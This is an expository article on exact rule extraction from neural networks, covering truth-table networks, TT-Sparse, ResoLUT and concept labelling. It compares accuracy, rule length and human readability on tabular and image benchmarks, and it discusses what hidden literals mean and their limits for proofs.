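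Passing 100 such tests doesn't guarantee that a verifier will be correct on the next problem. A stronger safeguard is to have the solver write down each step of its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* does this for binary networks. It reports fully checked results for 99% of its yes/no queries and 86% of its counting queries, compared with 62% and 4% for the best earlier methods.

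A proof about all valid records stays true when the population changes, but the model may become less accurate. Benamira and colleagues warn that their census model, trained on US data, would probably do badly in South America because one of its rules depends on country of birth. In the US, being born in Peru or Nicaragua identifies a small group of immigrants. In Peru, almost everyone was born in Peru, so the condition would no longer distinguish people. Any proof that the model's answers are stable would still hold there, and an auditor would need fresh data with known incomes to discover that many of those answers were wrong.

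## What does exactness cost in accuracy and in size?

Exact rules compute the same function as the model, but that function only approximates the world. If a bank uses an ordinary network with surrogate rules, the network approximates who will repay a loan, and the rules approximate the network. An exact rule model removes the second approximation, but the constraints that make it exact limit what training can learn, so it may predict repayment less accurately.

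Suppose applicants repay whenever their income exceeds their debts, and both amounts are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100,000. An ordinary network can subtract one amount from the other. A model that cuts each amount at 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 knows only which of 25 squares an applicant falls into. In the five squares where both amounts lie in the same range, half the applicants repay, and the model must give all of those in a square the same answer. These squares hold a fifth of all applicants, so even the best rule built from these bits is wrong about 10% of the time. With b evenly spaced thresholds per amount, the minimum error is

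1 / (2(b + 1))

Six thresholds lower it to 7.1% and fifteen to 3.1%, but each threshold adds another bit that can appear in the rules. Soegeng and colleagues, whose TT-Sparse system uses four to six thresholds per number, suggest that future versions could use literals that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. "Income exceeds debts" would then be a single literal.

### Accuracy on tables of data

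Soegeng and colleagues compared TT-Sparse with TabM, a neural network for tabular data that they consider the best of those without pre-training. They used 28 public datasets and scored yes/no predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Records | AUC of TT-Sparse | AUC of TabM | Literals in TT-Sparse's rules |
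|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 918 | 0.931 | 0.924 | 11 |
| Compas (rearrest) | 4,966 | 0.730 | 0.731 | 9 |
| Credit card default | 13,272 | 0.792 | 0.788 | 128 |
| Adult (census income) | 48,842 | 0.915 | 0.923 | 152 |
| Road safety | 111,762 | 0.776 | 0.885 | 236 |
| Jungle (a board game) | 44,819 | 0.892 | 0.997 | 262 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 423,680 | 0.855 | 0.980 | 194 |

The difference on heart disease is smaller than the standard errors, so it is best read as a tie. The losses at the bottom of the table are much larger. TT-Sparse ranks about 14% of pairs in the wrong order on Covertype, compared with 2% for TabM. On Jungle, the figures are 11% and 0.3%.

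Across all 28 datasets, TT-Sparse scores higher than TabM on eight, ties on one and scores lower on 19. The number of records seems to matter, since TT-Sparse scores lower on only one of the nine datasets with at most 1,000 records but on 18 of the 19 larger ones. A flexible network may need many examples to benefit from its flexibility, and TT-Sparse's constraints may keep it from fitting noise when there are only a few hundred records. The number of records can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap on the large census dataset is less than 0.01.

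TT-Sparse trails on all seven regression datasets. The gap is small for abalone age, with an R² of 0.533 against 0.549, but large for bike hire, with 0.696 against 0.955.

Some of these losses may come from TT-Sparse itself and not from requiring readable rules. On crime rates, TT-Sparse has an R² of 0.365 and TabM has 0.651. RuleFit, an older method that combines rules from decision trees with a linear model, reaches 0.654 with 79 literals. On road safety, a rule list called Classy has an AUC of 0.844, compared with 0.776 for TT-Sparse, but it uses 1,348 literals.

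Soegeng and colleagues, whose company deploys TT-Sparse commercially, ran the rival models themselves and chose which configuration of each to report. The near-ties therefore need independent confirmation more than TT-Sparse's large losses, which go against the researchers' commercial interest. They write in their impact statement that the method achieves interpretability "without sacrificing predictive performance", and their results support this on about a third of the datasets.

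The earlier TT-rules system of Benamira and colleagues looks better in its own tests. Without the steps that shorten the rules, it came within two percentage points of an ordinary neural network and of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on four datasets. On a fifth, California house prices, its typical error was 0.394, against 0.492 for the network and 0.532 for XGBoost. But XGBoost also did worse than a single decision tree (0.514), which suggests the researchers hadn't tuned it well. On the same data, TT-Sparse later had an R² of 0.710 and TabM 0.843.

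### Accuracy on images

The loss of accuracy is larger for photographs. In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira and colleagues report 41.6% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. The model uses 16-bit tables and a real-valued first layer, so its rules are exact only after that layer. Two early binary networks scored 27.9% and 44.2%, but Benamira and colleagues note that later ones reach 70% to 75%.

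They also measured how accuracy changes with table size on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, again with a real-valued first layer. Accuracy was 77.5% with four-bit tables, 84.3% with twelve-bit tables and 89.1% with 24-bit tables. A 24-bit table has nearly 17 million rows. Going from 20 to 24 bits multiplied the number of rows by 16 and added 1.3 percentage points of accuracy.

More recent networks do better. *ResoLUT* (Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues, 2026) starts with a ResNet, a standard image network, and replaces one layer at a time with small lookup tables. Each new layer is trained to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces. Every table has four input bits, so it has only 16 rows. The paper compares the result with other published networks, including LogicTreeNet, which is a convolutional network of logic gates, and the tree-shaped tables in *ConvLUT* (Andronic, Weng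 and colleagues, 2026).

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Gate operations per image | Arithmetic before the final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-table network, 6-bit tables | 50.10% | 565,000 | None |
| Truth-table network, 12-bit tables | 70.75% | 189 million | None |
| Truth-table network, 12-bit tables | 84.63% | 1.2 billion | Real-valued first layer |
| ConvLUT | 80.08% | 21 to 43 million (estimate) | None |
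| LogicTreeNet, largest version | 86.29% | 61 million | None |
| ResoLUT, 20 layers | 95.59% | 13.3 billion | Whole-number sums between layers |
| ResoLUT, 20 layers, twice the tables | 95.66% | 25 billion | Whole-number sums between layers |

The original ResNet scored 96.81%, so the 20-layer ResoLUT network loses only 1.2 points, but the two networks must disagree on at least 1.2% of the test images. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 pixels a side, a 56-layer ResoLUT network scores 53.69% and its ResNet 58.30%, so they disagree on at least 4.6%. The tables are therefore a surrogate when used to describe the ResNet. If deployed in its place, they are a new model, which a computer can describe exactly but a person can hardly read. The 20-layer version contains 6.39 million tables, and a person who spent one second on each would need 74 days.

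ResoLUT is not purely Boolean either. Between layers it keeps a whole number for each channel and position, and each block of layers adds a correction to that number. If the network stored only one bit, for "above 8", a block that raised the number from 10 to 11 would leave the bit unchanged, and the correction would be lost. Fojcik and colleagues tested this by rounding the numbers in an eight-layer version and briefly retraining it. Three bits were as accurate as full precision, but accuracy fell by 0.83 points with two bits and by 4.85 with one. This was a single run, but it gives some idea of how much accuracy a network can lose when it passes only yes/no values between layers.

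Adding more gates doesn't seem to close the accuracy gap on its own. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off as they widened a logic-gate network, because many of the added filters computed similar functions. They then grouped the filters and used more gates to choose a group for each image, which raised accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, from 10.55% to 13.35%. They acknowledge that logic-gate networks are still less accurate than established designs such as convolutional networks and transformers.

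### How long are the rules?

For tabular data, Benamira and colleagues report the sizes of an accurate version of their rule sets, which has real-valued weights in its final vote, and a small version, which has binary weights. "Complexity" is the total size of all the rules. The comparison includes generalised linear rule models, which learn a weighted list of short rules directly from the data. The HELOC dataset covers home-equity loans.

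| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rules | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | TT-rules, accurate | 0.851 | 288 | 22,896 |
| Adult | TT-rules, small | 0.842 | 130 | 673 |
| Adult | Generalised linear rule model | 0.852 | 16 | 23 |
| Compas | TT-rules, accurate | 0.687 | 42 | 4,893 |
| Compas | TT-rules, small | 0.664 | 13 | 155 |
| Compas | Generalised linear rule model | 0.685 | 16 | 20 |
| HELOC | TT-rules, accurate | 0.733 | 807 | 103,763 |
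| HELOC | TT-rules, small | 0.727 | 82 | 574 |
| HELOC | Generalised linear rule model | 0.732 | 104 | 104 |

On the census data, the accurate version averages about 80 conditions per rule. The small version is 34 times less complex and loses about one percentage point of accuracy. But the generalised linear model matches the accurate version with 16 rules, which are also exact because they are the model itself. Benamira and colleagues concede that it offers a better balance of accuracy and size, but add that it can't handle tasks with more than two classes.

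It also failed to train on the two genetic datasets, each with more than 20,000 features. On one of these, TT-rules was right 83.48% of the time, only 0.15 percentage points more than a linear model (83.33%). It produced 9,472 rules, which would take a person about 26 hours to read once at ten seconds per rule. TT-rules had a clearer advantage over a linear model on the other dataset, where it used 1,064 rules and had a typical error of 0.029, against 0.092 for the linear model and 0.028 for a neural network.

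A designer can estimate the size of a truth-table model before training but can't fix it. If half the rows of an n-bit table are positive and each becomes an AND of n literals, the unshortened rule has

n × 2ⁿ⁻¹

literals. This is 32 for a four-bit filter and 2,304 for a nine-bit one.

Complexity figures from different papers, or even from different rows of one table, may not measure the same thing. Benamira and colleagues report a complexity of 316,410 for a decision tree with 398 rules on the census data. A binary tree with 398 leaves has 795 nodes, and 398 × 795 is 316,410. The figure therefore seems to count the entire tree once for each rule, although a reader would only have to follow one path through it.

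### Small tables can form a large function

Depth adds to the size in a way that a count of tables doesn't reveal. Take a filter that reads a 3 × 3 patch of black-and-white pixels. It has nine input bits, so its table has 512 rows. A second filter of the same size reads a 3 × 3 patch of the first filter's outputs. The outputs at the edge of that patch depend on pixels one step further out, so the second filter's answer depends on a 5 × 5 patch of the image. A third filter extends this to 7 × 7. With L layers, the answer depends on (2L + 1)² pixels:

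| Layers | Pixels that can affect one output | Rows in a table over those pixels | Rows in the separate tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 49 | about 563 trillion | 1,536 |

The separate tables describe the network completely and exactly, and a computer can list them almost instantly. But a person who wants to know which images turn on a third-layer output still has to combine them. Suppose each first-layer output has a rule with three ANDs, and a second-layer rule requires all nine outputs to be 1. Substituting the first-layer rules into it gives up to 3⁹ = 19,683 ANDs. Some of these may contradict themselves or merge with others, but the result could easily still be too long to read.

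Real layers also have many channels, which can make even one filter's table too long to list. Andronic and colleagues avoid this by using trees of small tables, as do Fojcik and colleagues. Each of Fojcik and colleagues' trees reads 16 bits through four four-bit tables, whose outputs feed a fifth. The five tables have 80 rows in total, while a single 16-bit table would have 65,536.

The saving restricts what the tree can compute. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ yes/no functions of 16 bits, but the tree has only 2⁸⁰ possible settings, so it can compute only a tiny fraction of them. Most of the rest are probably useless for recognising images, but a designer can't be sure that the tree can compute the useful ones.

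### How people cope with long rule sets

The reader of a layered network can either read rules that refer to each hidden output by name or read the much longer rules that result from expanding those names. Small experiments with human subjects have compared these options.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes an experiment that varied whether a recurring group of conditions had its own name. The researchers expected names to save people time. But *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports that people in a study of this question answered more slowly when an explanation defined and reused a new concept than when it repeated the description each time, even though repetition gave them more lines to read. This suggests that naming the hidden outputs won't make a deep network easy to follow, though it doesn't mean that people would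 prefer to read 19,683 ANDs.

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) summarises a study in which Huysmans and colleagues used rules of seven sizes and found that people tended to take longer over more complex tasks. It also reports that Lage and colleagues found that rule size and repeated terms affected speed, accuracy and confidence. The paper adds that nobody had yet fully investigated how the different kinds of complexity affect understanding.

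These experiments may make rules look easier than they are. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports six experiments with 100 recruits each. The researchers kept only people who answered enough practice questions correctly, which left 88 and 73 in the two experiments on explanation size. They acknowledge that this screening may have raised the accuracy rates.

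The format of the rules matters as well as their number. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) tested 66 students who had passed a short test on reading rules. They took less than half as long with the paper's compact rule sets as with those of two rival methods, and they were least accurate with an ordered list joined by "else if". The researchers chose the dataset that produced the smallest models, so the results are weak evidence about rule sets with hundreds of conditions. Rules combined by a weighted vote are probably even harder to follow than an ordered list.

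Soegeng and colleagues write that studies suggest rule sets become "functionally unintelligible" above a complexity of 50, counted as the total number of literals, citing a 2019 paper by Lage and colleagues. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, which seems to describe the same research, varied the number of lines in a rule set and the number of terms in its output. It isn't obvious how this design would produce a limit on total literals. *Visualizing Rule Sets* summarises the findings as effects of size and repetition, without a cut-off. Fifty may be a sensible target, but it is safer to treat it as a rule of thumb than as a measured threshold.

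TT-Sparse itself exceeds that 50-literal limit on 20 of the 28 datasets. On the other eight, it matches or beats TabM or trails it by less than 0.02. It trails TabM on 17 of the 20 datasets where its rules are longer. The bank therefore gives up almost no accuracy when a short rule set is enough, but on a harder problem it may get rules that are both long and less accurate than a network.

The heart disease rules are short on average, at 11 literals, but the standard error is 15, so some training runs must have produced much longer rules than others.

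### Does accuracy have to suffer?

Rudin's case for interpretable models rests partly on the idea that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. She argues that when the set of such models, called a Rashomon set, is large, it often contains at least one that people can understand. The census results are consistent with her argument, since 16 short rules matched the accuracy of 288 long ones.

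Zhou expected networks to be more accurate on some problems, and Benamira and colleagues assume that rule-based models generally perform worse than neural networks and combinations of many models. Results on the Jungle and Covertype datasets support both views, at least for TT-Sparse. These results don't refute Rudin, because there may be a better readable model that nobody has found. But her argument doesn't provide a way to find it, so a bank still has to choose from the models available to it.

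The two sides may be generalising from different kinds of problem. Two yes/no models that are each right 70% of the time can disagree on up to 60% of cases, but two that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2%. So when the outcome is hard to predict, as rearrest is, very different functions can be equally accurate, and one of them may well be simple. When a network is almost always right, any model that matches its accuracy must compute nearly the same function. Such a model can be readable only if that function has a short description using the available literals.

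When no readable model matches the network, the choice depends on the relative harm of wrong decisions and wrong explanations. If each kind of mistake has a fixed cost, the network with approximate rules is better when

(accuracy lost by the exact model) × (cost of a wrong decision) > (fidelity gap) × (cost of a wrong explanation)

Suppose a network is right 95% of the time, its extracted rules have 97% fidelity, and an exact model is right 91% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the exact model makes 40 more wrong decisions than the network, while the extracted rules contradict the network 30 times. The network is the better choice if a wrong decision does at least as much harm as a wrong explanation. In software that sorts holiday photographs, a wrong decision probably does far more harm. On Compas, TT-Sparse and TabM perform about equally well, so the exact model has the advantage because choosing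 it sacrifices little accuracy.

The formula understates the harm from approximate rules because the fidelity gap leaves out cases like that of the loan applicant with no guarantor, where the rules match the network's answer but give a misleading reason. The harm from those explanations should also be counted on the right-hand side.

It also matters whether anyone can check the decision by other means. If a network flags a suspicious scan and a biopsy then shows whether it was right, the patient benefits from the more accurate network even if the rules describe it badly. A bank that refuses a loan has no such check, because it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

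## Do the yes/no conditions stand for anything meaningful?

A loan applicant can act on the condition "no guarantor" because she knows what a guarantor is. If the bank told her that "filter 12 outputs 0 at position 3", she could do nothing about it, even if the condition came from an exact rule and was the true reason the bank refused her. The conditions in a rule, called literals, can be named features from a table, pixels, or hidden literals, which stand for the output of a learned filter.

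### Named features

A reader can see whom a literal such as "works fewer than 25 hours a week" applies to and how to check it. Other literals contain names that the reader must decode first. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) includes spam-filter rules containing the condition "char_freq_21 > 0.0775". The 21 is apparently the hexadecimal code for an exclamation mark, so the condition is about how often a message uses one.

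A reader can understand a feature's name without knowing what the feature stands in for. The census rules about birth in Colombia or Ecuador turned out to be rules about Latin Americans. A rule from Elhadri and colleagues applies to people aged 20 or under who work at most 24 hours a week. Many of them are presumably students, although the census table has no column for studying. That proxy is probably harmless, but others aren't. If 30% of women and 10% of men in a town work short hours, a rule that refuses everyone who works short hours will refuse women three times as often as men, even though sex isn't one of its conditions.

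The heart disease rule that linked low cholesterol to a higher risk may be another case. If a hospital entered 0 whenever a patient's cholesterol hadn't been measured, "cholesterol below 168" would be true of every unmeasured patient, and the rule might reflect which hospital treated them. A reader can't tell from the rule alone and would have to count the zeros in the records.

### Pixels

The literal "the pixel in row 12, column 7 is white" is just as easy to check, but a reader learns almost nothing about the picture from it. Burkhardt and colleagues acknowledge that single pixels are hard to interpret. In their system, a pixel literal is also an unreliable guide to that pixel's own brightness, because they turn grey images into black and white ones by dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. If two neighbouring pixels both have a brightness of 0.4, where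 0 is black and 1 is white, the first rounds down to black and leaves an error of 0.4. The Floyd-Steinberg algorithm adds 7/16 of that error to the pixel on the right, which rises to 0.575 and becomes white, so the two equally grey pixels end up with opposite literals.

Burkhardt and colleagues get round this by drawing their rules as pictures, for which a longer rule may be better than a short one. A rule that uses only the two or three pixels that separate a 1 from a 7 may classify well, but it appears as a few scattered dots when drawn. A rule that specifies the whole stroke gives a shape a person can recognise.

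### Hidden literals

In a truth-table network, a filter's table shows exactly which patches turn its hidden literal on, but these might be 200 of the 512 possible patterns, with no obvious theme. In rules from ERIC and NeSyFOLD, the two systems that extract rules from ordinary image networks, a literal depends on all the convolutional layers before it, and nobody can list every image that turns it on.

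Even if the rules reproduce the network perfectly, their literals may not be the concepts the network uses, as a small example shows.

Suppose a network looks for corners in a patch of an image. One first-layer filter outputs h1, which is 1 if the patch contains a vertical edge. Another outputs h2, which is 1 if the same patch contains a horizontal edge. A filter in the next layer has the rule

h1 AND h2

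Now replace the first filter with one that outputs g1 = h1 XOR h2, which is 1 when exactly one of the two edges is present. Keep the second filter as it is and call its output g2. The rule in the next layer becomes

(NOT g1) AND g2

| h1 | h2 | h1 AND h2 | g1 | g2 | (NOT g1) AND g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

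The two rules agree in every row, so both networks compute the same function. The new filter reads the same patch as the old ones, so it stays within the fan-in limit and its table is no longer than theirs. A program can therefore extract exact rules from either network. One set of rules contains the literal "vertical edge" and the other contains "exactly one of a vertical and a horizontal edge", and no test of exactness gives a reason to prefer either set.

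There are 24 ways to recode two bits without losing information. Eight of them only swap or negate the bits, which leaves their meanings intact, and the other 16 mix the bits. For three bits, only 48 of the 40,320 ways leave the meanings intact.

Trained filters may still be meaningful. Training may favour simple codes, and the length of the rules gives some evidence of which code is simpler. If another rule needs "vertical edge" alone, the recoded network must write it as (g1 AND NOT g2) OR (NOT g1 AND g2), which takes four literals instead of one. Expanding every hidden literal into pixel literals also removes the ambiguity, since both networks then give the same function of the pixels, but it makes the rule much longer.

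The same thing happened in practice in *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991), which compared learning programs on three artificial problems about robots. On the first problem, one version of a program called AQ found that a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Another version found a logically equivalent rule with a single condition, on an attribute that the program had constructed and named "Pos16". To understand that condition, a reader has to trace it back through a chain of other constructed attributes.

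Constructed attributes can also make a rule clearer. In the second problem, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes have the first value on their lists. A DNF over the six conditions "this attribute has its first value" needs 15 ANDs and 90 literals to express this rule. One version of AQ constructed a new, easily understood attribute that counts the first values, and its rule was that the count equals two.

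### How researchers name hidden literals

Most methods name a hidden literal from the images that activate it most strongly. Ngan and colleagues describe an earlier method, Network Dissection, which compares a unit's most active regions with a collection of images annotated with objects, parts, textures and colours. A unit that matches none of these annotations gets no name, even if it responds to something a radiologist would recognise at once.

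NeSyFOLD's labelling program works similarly. For each kernel, Padalkar and colleagues take the ten annotated images with the strongest responses, keep only the part of each image where the kernel is active, and calculate how much of that part each annotated object occupies. In their example, one kernel scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers. A setting called the margin determines how many names to keep. With a margin of 0.1 the kernel is labelled "cabinets1 door1", and with 0.05 it would be labelled just "cabinets1", although cabinets account for only half of its score.

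The paper calls this score IoU, which normally stands for "intersection over union", but the formula divides by the size of the kernel's active region alone. For example, a kernel might respond to light switches that annotators marked as part of the wall. If the active region has 100 pixels and the wall has 5,000, the kernel scores 100/100 = 1 for "wall". The usual measure would give 100/5,000 = 0.02, a sign that "wall" poorly describes what the kernel detects.

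Padalkar and colleagues then checked the labels by hand. For test images that the rules classified correctly, they looked at the true literals in the rule that applied and counted a success if at least one concept in a literal's label was visible in the kernel's active region. The success rate rose with the margin, as they expected, because a larger margin puts more concepts in each label. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many concepts each label contains. If each concept were visible in 60% of images, independently of the others, a label with two concepts would succeed 84% of the time and one with four would succeed 97% of the time.

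The check also covers only literals that are true, so it can't detect when a kernel fails to respond to the object it is labelled with. Suppose the kernel labelled "bed" responds to only half of the images that contain beds. All its responses could still pass the check, but the rule "bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed" would treat the other half as having no bed.

In ERIC, a person names each literal. Ngan and colleagues give that person a heat map of the kernel's responses, combined over the ten images that activate it most, and a plot that ranks all the training images by response strength. In their network for classifying faces as male or female, the faces at the top of one plot had angular jaws and those at the bottom had round ones, so the researchers named that kernel's literal "angular jawbone". But the literal is true for every face with an above-average response, and the ten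 images are only 0.5% of the 2,000 in the training set. Faces near the threshold may differ in some other way.

Naming what varies isn't enough, because the reader also needs to know which end counts as "true". One of the chest X-ray rules is

DH AND NOT IB AND NOT N → healthy

A caption in the paper associates DH with blunting of the angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs (a sign of fluid), IB with a clear, pear-shaped heart, and N with fluid around the diaphragm. With those labels, the rule classifies a patient with a blunted angle and no clear heart outline as healthy. The paper's text instead describes the rule as requiring no blunting and a clear heart. The researchers presumably meant what the text says, but a doctor with only the rule and the caption would read two of the rule's three conditions backwards.

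Many kernels did not match anything that could be named. When Ngan and colleagues grouped the heat maps from the lung-fluid networks by the part of the chest they covered, 66% showed no clear anatomical region.

### Switching units off

Images that activate a kernel show what it responds to, but not whether the network depends on it. To test that, Ngan and colleagues replaced the outputs of chosen kernels with zeros and measured the network's accuracy. When they chose kernels at random, accuracy did not fall much until 60% to 70% of the kernels were zeroed.

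Some groups of kernels could substitute for each other. In the lung-fluid networks, one group responded to the area between the lungs, which includes the heart, and another to the corner where the heart meets the diaphragm. Switching off either group alone left the networks better than guessing, but switching off both reduced them to guessing. Someone who tested one group at a time could have concluded that neither was essential. The same problem arises with the rule "h1 OR h2" when both literals are true, because switching off either one doesn't change the result.

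These tests also complicate Ngan and colleagues' suggestion that the COVID-19 network used image greyness as a shortcut. The greyness kernel in the extracted rule belonged to the group with no clear anatomical region, and switching off that whole group barely changed the accuracy of the COVID-19 networks. Other kernels may also have carried information about greyness. Or the network may have hardly needed this kernel, and the rule-extraction program may have picked it because its bit happened to predict the network's answer. In that case, the literal would predict the decision well without being a reason for it.

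An analyst can do this more cleanly in a truth-table network, because a hidden literal has only two values. She can flip it, look up the result in the next tables and see exactly which decisions change. However, flipping it may create a combination of hidden literal values that no real input could produce.

### Labels have a fidelity gap too

A label such as "bathtub" is a surrogate for the literal it describes, so it has its own fidelity gap. To measure this gap, researchers could show volunteers the label and a random mix of new images, and ask whether the literal is true for each image. The researchers would then compare the answers with the network's bits, separately for "true" and "false" in case one is much rarer than the other.

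Small errors in labels add up. If volunteers are right about each of a rule's three literals 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will be right about all three on only 73% of images. So even if the rule is exact, a person applying it by eye will often get a different answer from the network.

### Units that respond to several things

Some units respond to several unrelated things, which makes any single name misleading. Burkhardt and colleagues mention filters that respond to both the head and the leg of a cat, and a training method by Zhang and colleagues that pushes each filter towards a single part. Burkhardt and colleagues prefer to leave the filter unchanged and describe it with a DNF, in which one AND might describe the head and another the leg. This is an advantage of writing a filter as a rule, at least when the formula is short, because the OR shows that the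 filter responds to two separate patterns, which the name "cat detector" would hide.

Another approach is to decide on the meanings in advance. *SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts from the input and then predict the answer from those concepts. People mark which concepts are present in each training example, and the network learns to predict those marks. A literal such as "red wings" then has a meaning because people supplied one. The drawback is the amount of annotation this requires.

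Supervision doesn't guarantee that a concept carries only its intended meaning. Any extra information it carries is called leakage. Suppose a network identifies birds and gives "red wings" a score between 0 and 1. It might learn to give red-winged birds a score of 0.95 if the background is sea and 0.85 if it is forest. Both scores are above 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the final layer can use the difference to infer the habitat. Someone who reads the model's explanation would think it relied only on the wings.

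Converting the score to a yes/no literal prevents this kind of leak, because 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1. Information can still leak through mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show a rare species with its wings hidden, and the network marks all 20 as "red wings" and "no wings visible". Both concepts could still be at least 98% accurate. This contradictory combination rarely occurs for other birds, so the final layer can use it to identify the rare species. With exact rules, an analyst might notice this, because the condition "red wings AND NOT wings visible" would appear in the list. She could also replace the predicted concepts with the human annotations. If accuracy then falls, the predicted concepts probably contained extra information.

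Pan and colleagues avoid the need for annotation by having their system discover the concepts itself. A person then names each concept by changing its value and watching how an image generated from it changes. This brings back the problem of naming concepts after training. They also note that the discovered concepts may not cover everything in the input, which makes it harder for their surrogate to match the original model.

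### XNNTab: readable descriptions of learned features

XNNTab, a system by Elhadri and colleagues, is designed to get meaningful features from an ordinary network for tabular data. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the network's last hidden layer as a larger set of features, only some of which are active for any one input. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. Each feature is meant to stand for one thing. Elhadri and colleagues took this idea from work on language models and say they assume it also holds for tables.

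The features are still just numbers, so a separate program describes them. For each feature, it takes the training records that activate the feature most strongly and looks for a short rule that picks them out. Elhadri and colleagues required the rules to have perfect precision on these records, so every training record that fits the rule should be one that strongly activates the feature. But a rule could qualify if it covered only 20% of the records that do. These are some of the results for the census data:

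| Description of the feature | Records that strongly activate it | Of these, records that fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| Not married, education below level 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 15,294 | 11,625 (76%) |
| Aged 20 or under, works at most 24 hours a week | 1,758 | 754 (43%) |
| Female, aged 18 or under, works at most 24 hours a week | 978 | 236 (24%) |
| Capital gain above 26,532, not classed as "other relative" | 226 | 185 (82%) |

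The descriptions are therefore approximate. In the third row, 742 of the 978 records that strongly activate the feature don't fit its description, so they belong to men, older women or women who work longer hours. If the model predicts a low income for one of these people, the feature may be part of the reason even though its description doesn't apply to them.

The descriptions also leave out how strongly a feature is active. The model multiplies each activation by a weight, so a feature can contribute different amounts for two people who fit the same description. Weak activations also contribute, even though the description covers only strong ones. The program finds no rule for some features that the model still uses. In one table Elhadri and colleagues class XNNTab as "fully interpretable", but their conclusion calls the rule-learning step "post-hoc and not always complete", which seems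 closer to the evidence.

The assumption that each feature stands for one thing also looks doubtful for the census data. Three of the features could be a single pattern split up, since they have almost the same description. Each describes unmarried people with less education who are under a certain age, which is about 38, 35 or 32 depending on the feature.

XNNTab predicts well. On the forest data its macro F1, an average of how well it does on each class, is 0.878, compared with 0.844 for a decision tree and 0.870 for the plain network. But each of those predictions has an average of 115 active features, and a complete explanation would have to cover all of them. These scores are for the model with its original features. Replacing each feature with the yes/no value of its description and retraining the final layer would make the descriptions exact, but Elhadri and colleagues don't report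 how accurate the resulting model would be.

### An exact formula that is wrong about the world

Suppose the literals are clear and the formula matches the network perfectly. The formula may still be wrong about the thing it is supposed to describe. Leandro's formula for MONK-3, the third robot problem, makes this easy to see, because it matches its network exactly and Thrun and colleagues published the correct rule. The formula is

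NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)

The formula doesn't say which body shape or which colour. Trying the twelve possible pairs shows that only an octagonal body and a blue jacket give the reported accuracy of 97.2%. The formula must therefore mean that a robot belongs to the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue. The rule published by Thrun and colleagues has an extra clause:

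(jacket is green AND holding a sword) OR (jacket is not blue AND body is not octagonal)

The benchmark's test set contains all 432 possible robots, so we can count where the two differ:

| Robots | Number | Published rule | Leandro's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body not octagonal, jacket not blue | 216 | Yes | Yes |
| Octagonal body, green jacket, holding a sword | 12 | Yes | **No** |
| All others | 204 | No | No |

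The formula gets 12 of 432 examples wrong, or 2.8%, because it lacks the clause about green jackets and swords. Leandro's paper says that the formula captures the true rule and attributes these errors to wrong labels in the data, but Thrun and colleagues put wrong labels only in the training set.

It isn't surprising that the network missed this clause, because a random draw of 122 training robots would include only three or four of the twelve that matter. Six of the training labels are wrong, so a learning program could easily mistake them for noise. The clause can be learned, though. In the 1991 comparison, a rule learner called mFOIL and several versions of AQ classified all 432 robots correctly. A conventional neural network trained with a penalty on large weights scored 97.2%, the same as Leandro's formula.

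For a robot with an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword, the formula gives "no" because of the octagonal body. This accurately explains the network's decision, but the correct answer is "yes". More careful extraction can't fix the error, because the formula already matches the network. Leandro's formula was also the method's best case on this problem, since accuracy averaged 71.4% over ten training runs. On real data there is no published rule to compare with, so a short, exact and plausible formula may look like a discovery about the world when it only describes one trained network.

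### What a proof needs

One reply is that a proof doesn't depend on what the hidden literals mean. The two corner-detecting networks compute the same function, so if a solver proves that no single-pixel change can alter one network's answer on an image, the result also holds for the other, even if their hidden literals differ. For the birthplace query, the auditor needs the birthplace column and the output to be meaningful, but can ignore the literals between them.

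To prove a property of a rule model, someone has to state it in terms that the solver can use. Nobody knows how to express "the car brakes whenever there is a pedestrian ahead" precisely in terms of pixels. An engineer might instead prove that the car brakes whenever the hidden literal labelled "pedestrian" is true. If that literal is false for 5% of images with pedestrians, the proof does not cover those images, which matter most because the car may fail to brake.

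Other uses of rules depend at every step on what the literals mean. A solver would not have flagged the greyness literal in the COVID-19 rule. Ngan and colleagues spotted it because they looked at the images and knew that greyness is not a symptom. Someone who edits a rule by hand also has to know what each literal stands for to avoid guessing.

| Use of the rules | What a person has to understand |
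|---|---|
| Checking that the rules and the network are equal | Which inputs are valid |
| Proving that small changes to an image don't alter the answer | Which changes are permitted |
| Proving that birthplace never affects a decision | The birthplace columns and the output |
| Telling an applicant why the bank refused her | Every literal in the reason |
| Editing a rule by hand | Every literal in the rule, and what it may be a proxy for |
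| Finding conditions that the model should not use | Every literal, and the subject itself |
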